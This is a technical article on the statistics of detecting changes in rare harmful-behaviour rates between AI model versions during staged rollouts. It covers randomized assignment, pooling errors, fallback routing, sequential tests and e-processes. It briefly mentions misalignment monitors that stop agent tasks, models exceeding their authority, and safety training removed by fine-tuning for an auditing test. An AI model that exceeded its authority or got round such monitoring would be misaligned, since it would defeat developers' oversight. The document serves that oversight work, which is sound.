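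Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model guards a password, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated maze with traps. But if only the new version is fine-tuned this way, the two versions' forecasts will have different errors, which makes the ratio of the forecasts harder to interpret.

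### Which errors cancel in a rate ratio

Suppose a method estimates the old version's rate at b₀ times its true value and the new version's at b₁ times. The estimated ratio is then

R × b₁/b₀

where R is the true ratio. If b₁ and b₀ are equal, the error cancels, however large it is. A fixed sentence that represents one harmful response in 1,000 gives the right ratio if it represents the same share for both versions. The average ranking bias in the Jones forecast also cancels if the two versions' risk scores climb equally fast with rarity, because the size of this bias depends only on that slope and the forecasting procedure.

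The other errors depend on the model. In the WildChat test, the under-prediction factor was 5 for the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 246 for the one with 27 billion. If two versions of a product differed that much, the estimated ratio would be too low by a factor of about 50. This is an extreme case, because these two models differ far more than consecutive versions usually do, and each factor comes from the model's worst deployment size.

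Jones and colleagues came closest to testing a comparison directly. They used forecasts to pick which of two Claude models would generate the more dangerous attack prompt for a fixed amount of computing. The forecasts were right in 63% of cases, while always picking the more common winner would have been right in 54%. When the true difference was more than a hundredfold, accuracy rose to 79%. The test compared sources of prompts, not versions of the model answering them, but it gives little reason to trust a forecast that one version's rate is double another's.

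Errors in the two versions' estimates cannot cancel for a failure mode that exists only in the new version. Suppose the old version's rate is one per million, all from a known fault. The new version halves that fault to 0.5 per million but introduces another at 1.5 per million. The total rate has therefore doubled. A classifier trained on old failures, a proposal steered toward the known fault, and an evaluation without the new triggering prompts could each miss the new fault and give a ratio of 0.5, leading the developer to report that the rate had halved.

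A sample of ordinary prompts can put an upper bound on how common such a fault could be. In the two-stratum example, suppose 900,000 risky replays per version show 81 events for the old version and 40 for the new one. The new version's rate on risky prompts is then at most about 0.69 times the old one's, with 95% confidence. If 3 million ordinary replays of the new version produce no events, the rule of three bounds its rate there at one per million. Together, these bounds put the overall ratio below about 1.8 with at least 90% confidence, which rules out a doubling with 3.9 million replays of the new version. If the ordinary rate is still 0.1 per million, the ordinary sample will contain no events about 74% of the time. A single event would raise the bound on the overall ratio to about 2.4, too high to rule out a doubling.

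## Randomizing users during a staged rollout

A busy product generates millions of turns a day, so live traffic can supply the events that replays lack. During a staged rollout, in which the new version's share of traffic rises in steps, both versions serve users at the same time. If the developer randomly assigns users to versions, it can compare the two groups directly.

Because users are assigned at random, on average every trait is equally common in both groups, whether or not anyone recorded it. Adjusting before-and-after data, by contrast, can correct only for differences that appear in the logs. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) points out that seasons and other product launches also affect both groups equally.

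If the users who secretly try to provoke the behavior make up 2% of two million users, and the developer randomly assigns half of all users to each version, each group will get about 20,000 of them, rarely more than 200 off. Randomization is less reliable at balancing a handful of people. If ten users cause most of the events, one group will get at least seven of them about a third of the time, so the statistical test has to allow for such chance imbalances.

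### Requests, conversations, users or organizations

The developer can randomize by request, conversation, user or organization. Smaller units give a larger number of independent assignments, but they make contamination, where one version's output affects the other's results, more likely.

Contamination is worst when the developer randomizes requests, because each version then continues conversations that the other partly wrote. Suppose the old version produces one event per million turns, half caused by its current reply and half by something in earlier replies, and the new version doubles both parts. If the developer splits requests evenly, both versions work from the same mixture of earlier replies, which adds 0.75 events per million turns to each. The measured rates are then 1.25 and 1.75, a ratio of 1.4 instead of 2.

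Randomizing requests minimizes clustering. If nothing has changed, each event is assigned to a version independently, even when one person causes several. When the developer randomizes users, all of a user's events come from the same version. This multiplies the variance of the split by Σk²/Σk, where k is the number of events from each user. If 54 events come from 18 users with three each, the factor is 3 and the comparison needs three times as much traffic. When the developer randomizes whole organizations, a single large customer can increase the variance far more. If one organization causes 20 of the 54 events and 34 others cause one each, the factor is about 8, and the 54 events provide only about as much information as seven independent ones.

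| Unit | Contamination | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Request | High, since each version continues the other's replies | Very little |
| Conversation | Memory features and edited files can carry output from one version to the other | Events in one conversation fall on the same side |
| User | Colleagues may share documents or code | All of a user's events fall on the same side |
| Organization | Low | A few large customers can dominate |

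For most chat products, it is sensible to randomize by user. Randomizing by organization may be better for coding agents that work on shared code, provided there are enough organizations.

Even with random assignment, a rate can mislead if the new version changes its denominator. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test on the MSN home page in which links opened in a new browser tab. The home page's average loading time rose by 8.3%, although the change had not slowed the page. Users no longer had to go back to the home page and reload it, so page loads fell by 7.8%, and the missing loads were mostly fast ones. Rates per tool call have the same weakness. Counting events per assigned user avoids it.

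### Early access to GPT-6 Astra

Many staged releases are not randomized. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 3, 2026), said the model would go first to "a limited set of organizations". These belonged to Daybreak Access, a program connected with OpenAI's cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A day later, Astra began to reach Business customers and subscribers to the $100 and $200 Pro plans (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). Enterprise customers had no access until an administrator turned it on.

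The products differed as well. Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* says Plus subscribers would get Astra in Codex and ChatGPT Work but not in regular Chat, and Free and Go users would not get it at all. Astra can also use up a subscriber's allowance faster than GPT-5.6 Sol, so Engadget advises readers who are running low to save it for tasks that need it. People who follow this advice will give Astra harder work than they give Sol.

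The safeguards around the model changed too. OpenAI added misalignment monitoring to all external Astra traffic that uses tools. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the monitor can pause or stop a task, and accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk get stricter refusals. Stopping a task after one bad action prevents any later ones, so the number of bad actions per task could fall even if the model hasn't improved.

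A first stage like this can reveal a new kind of failure, since one confirmed event proves that the failure exists. It can also give an upper bound on the behavior rate among these customers. If they had produced a hypothetical two million turns without a confirmed event, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.5 per million with 95% confidence, assuming independent turns and a grader that misses nothing.

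That limit would not apply to Plus subscribers, and it would not show whether Astra was better or worse than Sol. The direction of the bias is unclear because security teams may give a model more opportunities to exceed its authority but may also write tighter instructions. Comparing Astra with the same organizations' earlier use of Sol would remove differences between customers, but not changes in what they ask for. OpenAI's replay of the same Codex tasks through both models is better evidence.

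The later stages could have supported a stronger comparison. Engadget reports that eligible accounts would get Astra gradually, but not how OpenAI chose the order. If the order was random, Plus accounts with access and those still waiting were comparable until the rollout ended.

Because users choose which model gets which task, the developer would have to compare all the traffic of both groups, including turns that people with access still sent to Sol, and this dilutes the effect. If people with access sent a representative 40% of their turns to a version with twice Sol's behavior rate, their group's overall rate would be only 1.4 times the other group's. By the usual formula, detecting that difference takes about 92 million turns per group, compared with 18 million for a doubling. The same approach works for organizations if the developer randomizes the offer of access and compares everyone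 who got the offer with everyone who did not.

### The Friday and Saturday reversal

Even a properly randomized rollout can give the wrong answer if the developer pools data from stages in which different shares of users got the new version. Crook, Frasca, Kohavi and Longbotham (2009) warn of this in *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web*. In a simplified example from their work at Microsoft, a website has a million visitors a day and measures its conversion rate, the share of visitors who take a desired action. The new version (the treatment) gets 1% of visitors on Friday and 50% on Saturday, and the old version (the control) gets the rest.

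| Version | Friday | Saturday | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20,000 of 990,000 (2.02%) | 5,000 of 500,000 (1.00%) | 25,000 of 1,490,000 (1.68%) |
| Treatment | 230 of 10,000 (2.30%) | 6,000 of 500,000 (1.20%) | 6,230 of 510,000 (1.22%) |

The treatment has a higher conversion rate than the control on each day but a lower one overall. Visitors convert only about half as often on Saturday, when 98% of the treatment's visitors arrived but only 34% of the control's. This is Simpson's paradox with the day as the stratum. Assignment was random on both days, so the error comes entirely from combining the two days.

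The same problem can distort a comparison of behavior rates. Suppose two identical versions each produce one event per million turns on weekdays and 1.4 per million on weekends, with equal total traffic every day. If the new version gets 1% of traffic from Monday to Friday and 50% over the weekend, its pooled rate for the week will be 29% higher than the old version's.

### Comparing within each period

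The remedy is to compute both rates separately within each period when the treatment's share of users was constant, then combine the periods using the same weights for both versions. Friday and Saturday had equal traffic, so a simple average of the two days gives 1.75% for the treatment and 1.51% for the control.

Levin (2021), in *Analyzing Experiments with Changing Cohort Allocations*, tested this remedy on simulated data from Yelp-style experiments. Both versions converted 15% of users in winter and 30% in spring, while the new version's share of traffic rose from 10% to 50%. Pooling the two periods gave 20.4% for the old version and 27.5% for the new one. Weighting each period by its total traffic gave 22.5% for both. A regression with the period as an extra variable performed about as well and is easier to extend if the shares also differ by region or, in an AI rollout, by subscription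 plan.

For rare behaviors, weighting by total traffic gives the canary stage too much influence. If a canary stage at 1% and a later stage at 50% have equal total traffic, each canary event adds 50 times as much to the new version's estimated rate as an event from the later stage. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio, with periods as strata, avoids this by giving most of the weight to the balanced 50% stage. In the Friday and Saturday example, this ratio is 1.20, while the simple averages give 1.16.

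The developer could also discard the canary stage, which in this case would lose only about 4% of the information. The last stage must then be long enough to cover a normal week.

A longer last stage can still leave bias, because frequent users tend to arrive early. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* considers experiments that assign users on their first visit and never move them. The users assigned in the last stage are then mostly infrequent users. In the blog's simulation of a fantasy football site, raising the new version's share from 10% to 50% halfway through made the worse version look better in a naive analysis. Grouping users by the stage in which they were assigned removes this bias. If the rollout instead moves existing users from the old version to the new one, the developer should compare the groups within each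 calendar period.

Systems that automatically shift traffic toward whichever version appears to be performing better make the problem harder, since each version's share of traffic may change after every user. In the same fantasy football setting, such a system ended with fewer conversions than a conventional test in 267 of 300 simulations.

### Checking the assignment

An A/A test sends two random groups to the same version. The group sizes should match the plan, and about 5% of comparisons should be significant at the 5% level. Several Microsoft systems have failed this test. A shared cache can cause a failure, for example, because pages for a group with 90% of the traffic are in the cache more often and load faster.

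Running an A/A test on a one-in-a-million behavior would take as much traffic as the real comparison, so the developer can use more common measures instead, such as tool calls per user. The developer can also easily check the planned statistical test on old logs by splitting the old version's users at random 1,000 times and running the test on each split. At the 5% level, about 50 splits should produce a false alarm. If the test wrongly treats turns as independent and the design effect is 3, about 170 will.

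Another check uses a chi-square test to compare the number of users in each group with the planned shares. In an example from SRM Checker's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an experiment planned for 500 users per group gets 600 and 400, which would happen by chance about once in four billion experiments. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* reports that about 6% of the company's experiments have a mismatch. Microsoft runs the check before revealing any results and treats a p-value below 0.0005 as a failure.

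The missing users are often those whom the change affected most. When MSN increased the number of cards in an image carousel from 12 to 16, some people became so active that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them, which made engagement appear to fall. The result reversed once Microsoft corrected the error. Similarly, an AI developer could lose its most important data if a new version caused more users to trigger an abuse filter that also deleted their logs.

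Passing the check is only weak reassurance for rare behaviors. In a rollout to a million people, losing 100 of the 10,000 canary users gives a p-value of about 0.3, even though those 100 users could have produced most of the events. The check should count assigned users rather than turns.

### Requests that go to another model

Users assigned to one model version sometimes get answers from another. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that when a classifier flags a request to Opus 5.5, the system may send it to Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. The conversation then stays on the less capable model unless the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, and API customers have to opt in to it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar system that sent high-risk GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to GPT-5.2.

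Sorting events by the model that answered can produce a large false improvement when risky requests are rerouted from the new version to the old one. For example, two identical versions might each have 90 events per million on the riskiest 1% of requests and 0.1 per million on the rest. Each is assigned half the users, but 80% of the new version's risky requests go to the old one. The new version's measured rate will then be about 0.28 per million and the old version's about 1.7, a sixfold difference. Sorting by assigned version gives 1.0 per million for both.

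Comparing users by assigned version measures the whole deployed system, including the fallback. To compare the models themselves, the developer can run the same classifier on the old group's requests without triggering the fallback, then exclude the part of each conversation from the first flagged request onward in both groups. Flags that depend on the model's response are unsuitable for this. The exclusion also removes the riskiest requests, which the developer would have to study by replaying them.

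Fallback rules can change during a rollout. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a classifier update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. A developer should start a new period on the date of such a change, just as it would when the new version's share changes.

### Choosing the new version's share

A small canary exposes few people but collects events slowly. The table shows calculated results for a product with 20 million turns a day and an old rate of one event per million. The detection times assume 80% power and a single one-sided 5% test at the end.

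| New version's share | Days to detect a doubling | Extra events by then | Extra events on day one if the rate rises 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | 8 | 20 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9 | 99 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 9 | 198 |
| 25% | 2.2 | 11 | 495 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 18 | 990 |

If the rate doubles, the canary prevents only about ten events and takes nearly six weeks to detect the problem. It is much more valuable when the increase is very large. After a 100-fold rise, a 1% canary would produce about 20 events on the first day, about as many as the other 99% of traffic, so the increase would be unmistakable. An equal split would produce almost 1,000 extra events that day.

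This favors giving the new version to a small share of users for long enough to catch a disaster, then moving quickly to an equal split. A share above 50% exposes more people to the new version and makes the comparison less precise, so the only reason to go higher is that the developer has decided to launch.

### Keeping some users on the old version

After launch, the developer can keep a small random group of users, called a holdback, on the old version. With 5% of users in the holdback and the same 20 million turns a day, it takes about ten days to detect a doubling in the behavior's rate. Detecting a 25% rise takes about four months, far longer than most rollouts last. The holdback also shows the old version's rate on current traffic as it changes, which archived logs can't do.

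The company has to keep serving the old model and apply any change to the system prompt or grader to both groups. If the new version turns out to be safer, users held back on the old one are exposed to more harm, which is a reason to end the holdback once the result is clear. People who choose to stay on the old version are not a substitute for a randomly assigned group, because their choice brings back the traffic differences that random assignment removes. For example, someone who still picks GPT-5.6 Sol from the menu may be saving a usage allowance or doing easier work.

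## Testing repeatedly while the rollout proceeds

During a rollout, new counts arrive every day, and the developer wants to act on them. The sample sizes given so far are for a single analysis at the end. If the developer runs the same test every day and stops at the first significant result, the false alarm rate will be much higher than the test's stated level, because each additional test is another chance for a false alarm.

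If the accumulated data is tested at five equally spaced points, each time with a two-sided test at the 5% level, an unchanged version triggers at least one false alarm about 14% of the time (calculated). This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each later test reuses the earlier data. The probability of a false alarm keeps rising with more tests and approaches 100% if testing never ends.

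*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) simulates a trial with 20 looks at the data and a false-alarm target of 2.5%. Uncorrected tests raised false alarms in 13% to 15% of trials. A Bayesian rule that stopped once the treatment had a 97.5% posterior probability of being better also missed the target, with about 13.5% false alarms. Meeting the target required raising that threshold to about 99.8%.

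### Planning the looks in advance

Group-sequential tests, which come from clinical trials, divide the permitted false-alarm rate among a planned series of looks at the data. Pocock's method uses the same p-value threshold at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's is very strict early and close to an ordinary test at the end. The table shows the standard limits for five looks and a two-sided 5% test.

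| Method | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 | Overall false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 14% |
| Pocock | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 5% |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 0.0005% | 0.13% | 0.84% | 2.3% | 4.1% | 5% |

Alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, makes the schedule flexible. The developer chooses a function that sets how much of the false-alarm allowance, alpha, the test may have used by each point in data collection. For rare behaviors, it makes sense to measure progress in events rather than days. Suppose the plan is to collect 54 events at equal exposure, and the usable share of the allowance grows with the square of progress. After 27 events, a one-sided 5% test may have used a quarter of its allowance, or 1.25%. If this is the first look, the developer raises an alarm when at least 20 of the 27 events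 came from the new version, which would happen 0.96% of the time if both versions had the same rate.

The developer can skip a look and save its allowance for later, but has to know roughly how much data the test will collect in total. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* simulated what happens when that estimate is wrong. A test planned for 250 users per group that continued to 500 had a false-alarm rate of 7% to 8% instead of 5%. A test planned for 750 that stopped at 500 had a rate of 1% to 3%, because stopping early left part of the allowance unused.

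### Sequential tests in vaccine safety

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, has no fixed schedule. It compares two specific hypotheses after every observation. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes the version for counts of adverse events, in which the rate ratio is either 1 or some chosen value r. If the old rate predicts μ events by now and x have occurred, the test's score is

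x ln r − (r − 1)μ

When testing for a doubled rate, each observed event adds 0.69 to the score, and each event expected at the old rate subtracts 1. With 5% false alarms and 80% power, Wald's approximate limits are 2.77 for an alarm and −1.56 for accepting that the rate has not changed. If the old rate is exactly one per million turns, the test needs on average about 5 to 6 million turns of the new version when the rate has doubled and about 4.4 million when it is unchanged (calculated), compared with 9.1 million for the single test.

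The test is efficient only if r is close to the true ratio. With r set to 2, the score falls on average whenever the true ratio is below about 1.44, so the test will usually accept a version whose rate has risen by 30%.

Kulldorff and colleagues removed the need to choose r in their maximized version, MaxSPRT, published in 2011 for drug and vaccine surveillance. At every look it uses the ratio that best fits the data, x/μ, which turns the score into

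μ − x + x ln(x/μ)

when x is above μ, and zero otherwise. Because the test picks the most suspicious ratio after seeing the data, it needs a higher alarm limit. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that analysts compute this limit beforehand from the model, the false-alarm rate, the number of looks and the expected sample size at each look.

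For continuous surveillance that ends once the old rate predicts ten events, the limit for a 5% test is about 3.5. At a base rate of one event per million turns, a single event in roughly the first 11,000 turns would then set off the alarm. A developer may therefore want to require several events before an alarm.

Basic MaxSPRT treats the historical rate as known. Li and Kulldorff's conditional version accounts for the uncertainty in a rate estimated from a limited number of events. Suppose the old model had 10 events in 10 million turns and the new one has 9 in 3 million. Basic MaxSPRT gives a score of 3.9, while the conditional version gives 2.7, although it has its own alarm limit.

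Neither version protects against an outdated historical rate. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network that monitors health records, tested its sequential methods on older vaccines. The whole-cell vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis appeared to cause fewer seizures than its acellular successor, the opposite of what the team expected from earlier studies. Recorded seizure rates had risen strongly over time, most likely because data collection had improved. A more sensitive grader would likewise make a new model look worse. A randomized rollout avoids this problem by using the old version's current traffic as the baseline.

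### A test for a doubling that allows unlimited looks

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm rate no matter how often the developer checks the results or when the test stops. It needs only simple arithmetic when the two versions run side by side.

Let s be the new version's share of exposure. Lindon and Malek (2020) show in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* that for Poisson events, the probability that the next event comes from a given version depends only on the exposure shares and the rate ratio. The overall rate can rise and fall during the day without changing this probability. If both versions have the same rate, the next event comes from the new version with probability s. If the new version's rate is twice the old one's, the probability is 2s/(1 + s).

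The developer starts with evidence E = 1 and multiplies it after every event by the probability of that outcome under a doubling, divided by its probability under no change:

- by 2/(1 + s) if the event came from the new version
- by 1/(1 + s) if it came from the old version

The test raises an alarm when E reaches 20. At equal exposure, each event from the new version multiplies E by 4/3, and each event from the old version multiplies it by 2/3. Eleven events in a row from the new version would bring E to about 24, and 39 events from the new version with 20 from the old would bring it to about 22. When the new version has a 1% share, the factors are 1.98 and 0.99, so five early events from it are enough to raise an alarm.

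#### Why false alarms stay below 5%

If the rates are equal, the average factor is

s × 2/(1 + s) + (1 − s) × 1/(1 + s) = 1

so no event is expected to raise or lower E. Sokolova and Sokolov describe such a process as a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed, with E as the gambler's wealth. If the new version is better than the old one, the average factor is below 1.

The 5% guarantee follows from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose the developer freezes E the first time it reaches 20. Freezing doesn't change its expected value, because the later factors would have averaged 1. The expected value of the frozen E is therefore still 1 after any number of events. Let q be the probability that E has reached 20 by then. Those cases contribute at least 20q to the expected value, and the other cases contribute at least 0. So 20q is at most 1, and q is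 at most 5%. This bound holds for every number of events, so it also holds for a test that never ends.

E is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is never negative and, if there is no change, has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time. In general, the alarm limit is 1/α for a false-alarm rate of α. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses the same limit to check whether a deployed model's stated confidence still matches its accuracy.

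#### Changing shares and adding strata

The average factor is 1 for every value of s, so the developer can raise the share from 1% to 10% to 50% and keep multiplying the same E. Each event's factor uses the share in force when the event occurred, which avoids the error of pooling stages with different shares. The developer can even cut the share because E has started to rise. The method only requires that the developer set s before the events it applies to and record it correctly. If the share rises to 10% but the calculation still uses 1%, an unchanged version will typically trigger the alarm after about 50 events.

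The test handles strata in the same way, using the new version's share of exposure in the stratum where each event occurred. In the invented chat and agentic product, the new version improved by 20% in both strata but had 46 events to the old version's 29 because it served more agentic work. With the correct shares of 15/33 for chat and 5/7 for agentic work, E is 0.002. With a pooled share of 50%, E would be 4.4, and it would reach 20 with a little more than twice as much traffic.

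### How long an alarm takes

Consider an invented service with 100 million turns a day and a behavior whose rate doubles from one to two per million. The new version produces 200s events a day on average and the old version 100(1 − s), so ln E grows by an average of

200s ln 2 − 100(1 + s) ln(1 + s)

per day. An alarm requires ln E to reach ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by the daily growth gives the times below. They are average-growth approximations, which ignore random variation and the amount by which E overshoots 20.

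| New version's share | Average daily growth of ln E | Approximate time to alarm | New version's turns by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.38 | 8 days | 7.9 million |
| 10% | 3.4 | 0.9 days | 8.9 million |
| 50% | 8.5 | 0.35 days | 18 million |

Individual alarms come much sooner or later than this. At a 50% share, about half of real doublings trigger an alarm within 43 events, or seven hours, and about 80% do so within 80 events, or 13 hours. These figures are also approximations.

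Evidence carries over between stages. If the developer runs the canary at 1% for one day, then at 10% for half a day, and then moves to 50%, a doubling of the behavior's rate would trigger an alarm after about 1.6 days in total.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5% to 10% of traffic to a changed prompt and watching latency, error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. That is reasonable for common problems. With a 10% share, it would also be long enough for the invented service to catch a typical doubling of a one-in-a-million behavior, but a service with 5 million turns a day would need about 18 days.

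### Unknown ratios and confidence sequences

E, which measures the evidence for a doubling, responds slowly to very large changes and can miss small ones. If the rate rises 100-fold while the new version handles 1% of traffic, it still takes about five events from that version to trigger the alarm. If the rate rises by less than about 40%, E shrinks on average.

The developer can instead divide the initial E among several ratios. For a ratio R, the factors are R/(1 + (R − 1)s) for an event from the new version and 1/(1 + (R − 1)s) for an event from the old. Suppose a quarter of the initial E goes to each of the ratios 1.5, 2, 5 and 20. The total is still an e-process, so the alarm limit stays at 20. After a 100-fold rise, two early canary events would usually be enough to reach it. However, to reach the limit alone, the part assigned to a doubling would have to grow 80-fold instead of 20-fold,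 which takes about 46% longer.

Lindon and Malek average the evidence over a continuous range of alternatives, which gives a closed formula when the shares are constant. A very wide range weakens the test. After 40 events from the new version and 20 from the old at equal exposure, the test aimed at a doubling has E = 30 and has raised its alarm. A test that gives equal weight to every possible value of the new version's share of events has E = 4.5.

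These tests also yield a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with at least 95% probability, all contain the true ratio. To find the interval at a given moment, the developer tests every possible ratio in the same way and keeps each one if the evidence against it has not reached 20. After the 40 and 20 events, the evenly spread test gives an interval of about 0.87 to 5.0. The ordinary 95% interval is 1.2 to 3.4, but it is valid only if the developer planned to analyze the data at that point.

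Confidence sequences are also useful after an alarm because they remain valid when a test stops early, even though stopping early biases the observed ratio upward. For example, at equal exposure, an alarm after 43 events requires a split of at least 30 to 13, so the observed ratio must be at least 2.3 even if the true ratio is 2.

### Use in software releases and language models

Netflix has published much of the applied work on this problem. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that the company's earlier canary system used tests designed for a single analysis, but developers ran them repeatedly to find faults early. This practice motivated the move to sequential tests.

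Lindon and Malek describe a canary test at a large streaming company where a bug affected about 60% of devices. The test compared the number of successful video starts under each version and detected the bug in less than a second. Successful starts are extremely frequent, so a drop soon shows up. A rare behavior may take days to produce as many events.

*Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (Lindon and Kallus, 2024) covers a closer equivalent, support calls and crash reports from people using an experimental version of a product. Its method also allows the event rate to vary over time, and it will eventually detect any lasting difference between the versions' average rates.

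Researchers have begun to apply sequential tests to language models. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that gives the same prompts to two models, scores each response, and bets on the difference between the scores. A tolerance setting lets the auditor ignore small differences. The researchers removed the safety training from three open-weight models by fine-tuning and checked whether the test detected a change in toxicity. For Llama 3 8B, it detected even the least altered checkpoints in almost 80% of runs of 2,000 samples, with false alarms below 5%. This works with 2,000 samples because every response gets a toxicity score, but that many prompts would almost never produce a one-in-a-million event.

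Some related methods monitor token probabilities or individual responses rather than differences in behavior rates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 commercial model endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. It tracks the probabilities a model gives to individual tokens, which can reveal that a provider has changed the model but not whether the model behaves worse. This could still help a developer whose grader runs on another company's model notice that the grader has changed. E-valuator, a 2025 method by Sadhuka and colleagues summarized in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), uses an e-process to judge step by step whether a single response is likely to end in a wrong answer.

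Little has been written about comparing model versions during a release. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that canary methods come from ordinary software and that their use for model releases under shifting data has had "little formal treatment".

### Group-sequential or anytime-valid?

Spotify uses group-sequential tests because its data arrive in daily batches and it can usually estimate an experiment's maximum size. In its simulation with 14 looks, these tests had 90% to 93% power, while the anytime-valid tests had 67% to 72%. Even a Bonferroni correction for 14 looks reached 75%. Testing after every observation raised the anytime-valid tests' power only slightly, to between 71% and 77%. Sokolova and Sokolov found a similar gap with 20 looks (86.1% power for a group-sequential test and 72.3% for an e-process), but they report that the e-process has more power under continuous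 monitoring.

The size of the gap depends on the test and on how well the developer tunes it. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) reports that in one setting where a single test had 90% power, a representative e-process had 44%. The paper proposes a method that bases its decision on the likely result of a planned final test, and reports 91% power for it with a maximum sample 2% larger. This method also requires a maximum sample size.

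To detect the doubling of a one-in-a-million rate with 80% power at equal exposure, a single test needs 54 events. For the same power, an O'Brien-Fleming test with five looks needs at most about 56, and the anytime-valid test needs about 80 (calculated). The comparison is somewhat unfair to the anytime-valid test, because it can keep collecting evidence after 80 events without exceeding its false-alarm limit, while the group-sequential test has used its full false-alarm allowance by its last look.

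A developer who will hold both versions at 50% for a fixed two weeks and grade once a day should use a group-sequential test. But rollouts rarely keep to a fixed schedule. Managers may shorten a stage, a serious incident may prompt extra looks, and the developer may not know how long the old version will stay available. An anytime-valid test remains correct in all these cases. The developer can also run both tests and give each half of the 5% allowance, which sets the anytime-valid test's alarm threshold at 40 and the group-sequential test's level at 2.5%.

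### Late grades and repeated events

An event counts as evidence only after a reviewer confirms it. If review takes a day and the new version handles 50% of traffic, a doubling of the behavior's rate triggers an alarm after about 1.35 days instead of 0.35, and the new version causes about 50 extra events during the wait. At a 1% share, the same delay results in one extra event. A developer with slow reviewers should keep the share small until the reviewers catch up.

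Grading delays can also create false evidence if reviewers work through the new version's flags first. Suppose two versions have the same rate and equal exposure, but reviewers have graded all of the new version's events and only half of the old one's. The new version's rate will then appear to be twice the old one's. To prevent this, the developer can update E only when reviewers have finished every flag from a given block of time. For each event, the developer should still use the share in force when the response occurred, not when the grade arrived.

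Grades that are revised after an interim look also cause problems. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential methods generally assume that data from earlier looks will not change, but health records often do. A developer should wait for final grades before counting an event, or at least keep provisional grades out of the formal test.

When the developer randomizes users, repeated events from one user break the guarantee more directly. At equal exposure, three events from the same person multiply E by either 2.37 or 0.30 with equal probability, so the average multiplier is 1.33 instead of 1. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* warns of excess false alarms in a similar situation, where each user's measurements accumulate during an experiment. The simplest fix is to count only each user's first confirmed event.

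### Many behaviors at once

With K behaviors, a Bonferroni correction raises each behavior's alarm limit from 1/α to K/α. For 20 behaviors, the limit is 400. Since ln 400 is twice ln 20, the average time to an alarm doubles, to about 16 days at a 1% share and 0.7 days at 50%. The developer can give severe behaviors more of the 5% false-alarm allowance. If two of them share half of it, their limit is 80 each, and the limit for each of the other 18 is 720.

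The correction must match how the team looks at the data. *Mitigating the Winner's Curse While Controlling Multiplicity* (2026) simulates drug trials that compare several doses and finds that limits designed for planned looks produce too many false alarms when analysts add extra looks. Bonferroni limits for e-processes do not have this problem.

A less strict method, e-BH, limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It flags the k behaviors with the most evidence if each has an E of at least K/(kα). With 20 behaviors and a 5% target, four behaviors that each have an E of 100 would all raise alarms, although none would pass the Bonferroni limit. e-BH suits a dashboard that researchers use to decide what to investigate. The Bonferroni limit is safer for automatic rollbacks because a single false alarm can stop the release.

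### When to widen the release

A stage without alarms may have been too short to detect a change, so before widening the release the developer needs evidence that the rate has not risen by more than a stated amount. To test for a doubling, the developer can use 1/E. If the true ratio is 2 or higher, the expected value of 1/E never exceeds 1, so by the same inequality the probability that 1/E reaches 20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore raise an alarm when E reaches 20 and rule out a doubling when E falls to 0.05.

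On the invented service, if the behavior's rate hasn't changed, ruling out a doubling takes about 10 days at a 1% share. Few companies would wait that long, but an early stage can have a looser requirement because it exposes fewer people. The table gives an example in which each stage uses only the evidence collected during that stage.

| New version's share | Widen after ruling out | Approximate time if the rate is unchanged |
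|---|---|---|
| 1% | A tenfold rise | 11 hours |
| 10% | A threefold rise | 10 hours |
| 50% | A doubling | 12 hours |

These are also approximations based on average growth. In the first stage, 35 events from the old version and none from the new would be enough. Each stage should still last at least a full day, and preferably include a weekend, because ten hours of traffic may not include the tasks or users that cause trouble.

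Some versions will take a long time to reach either limit, so the plan needs a maximum length. At equal exposure, for example, E barely changes on average if the true ratio is about 1.4. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian include a rule for accepting that any difference is too small to matter, which caps the number of observations a canary can require. A developer can also decide beforehand that an unresolved test leads to a longer stage or a management decision rather than automatic expansion.

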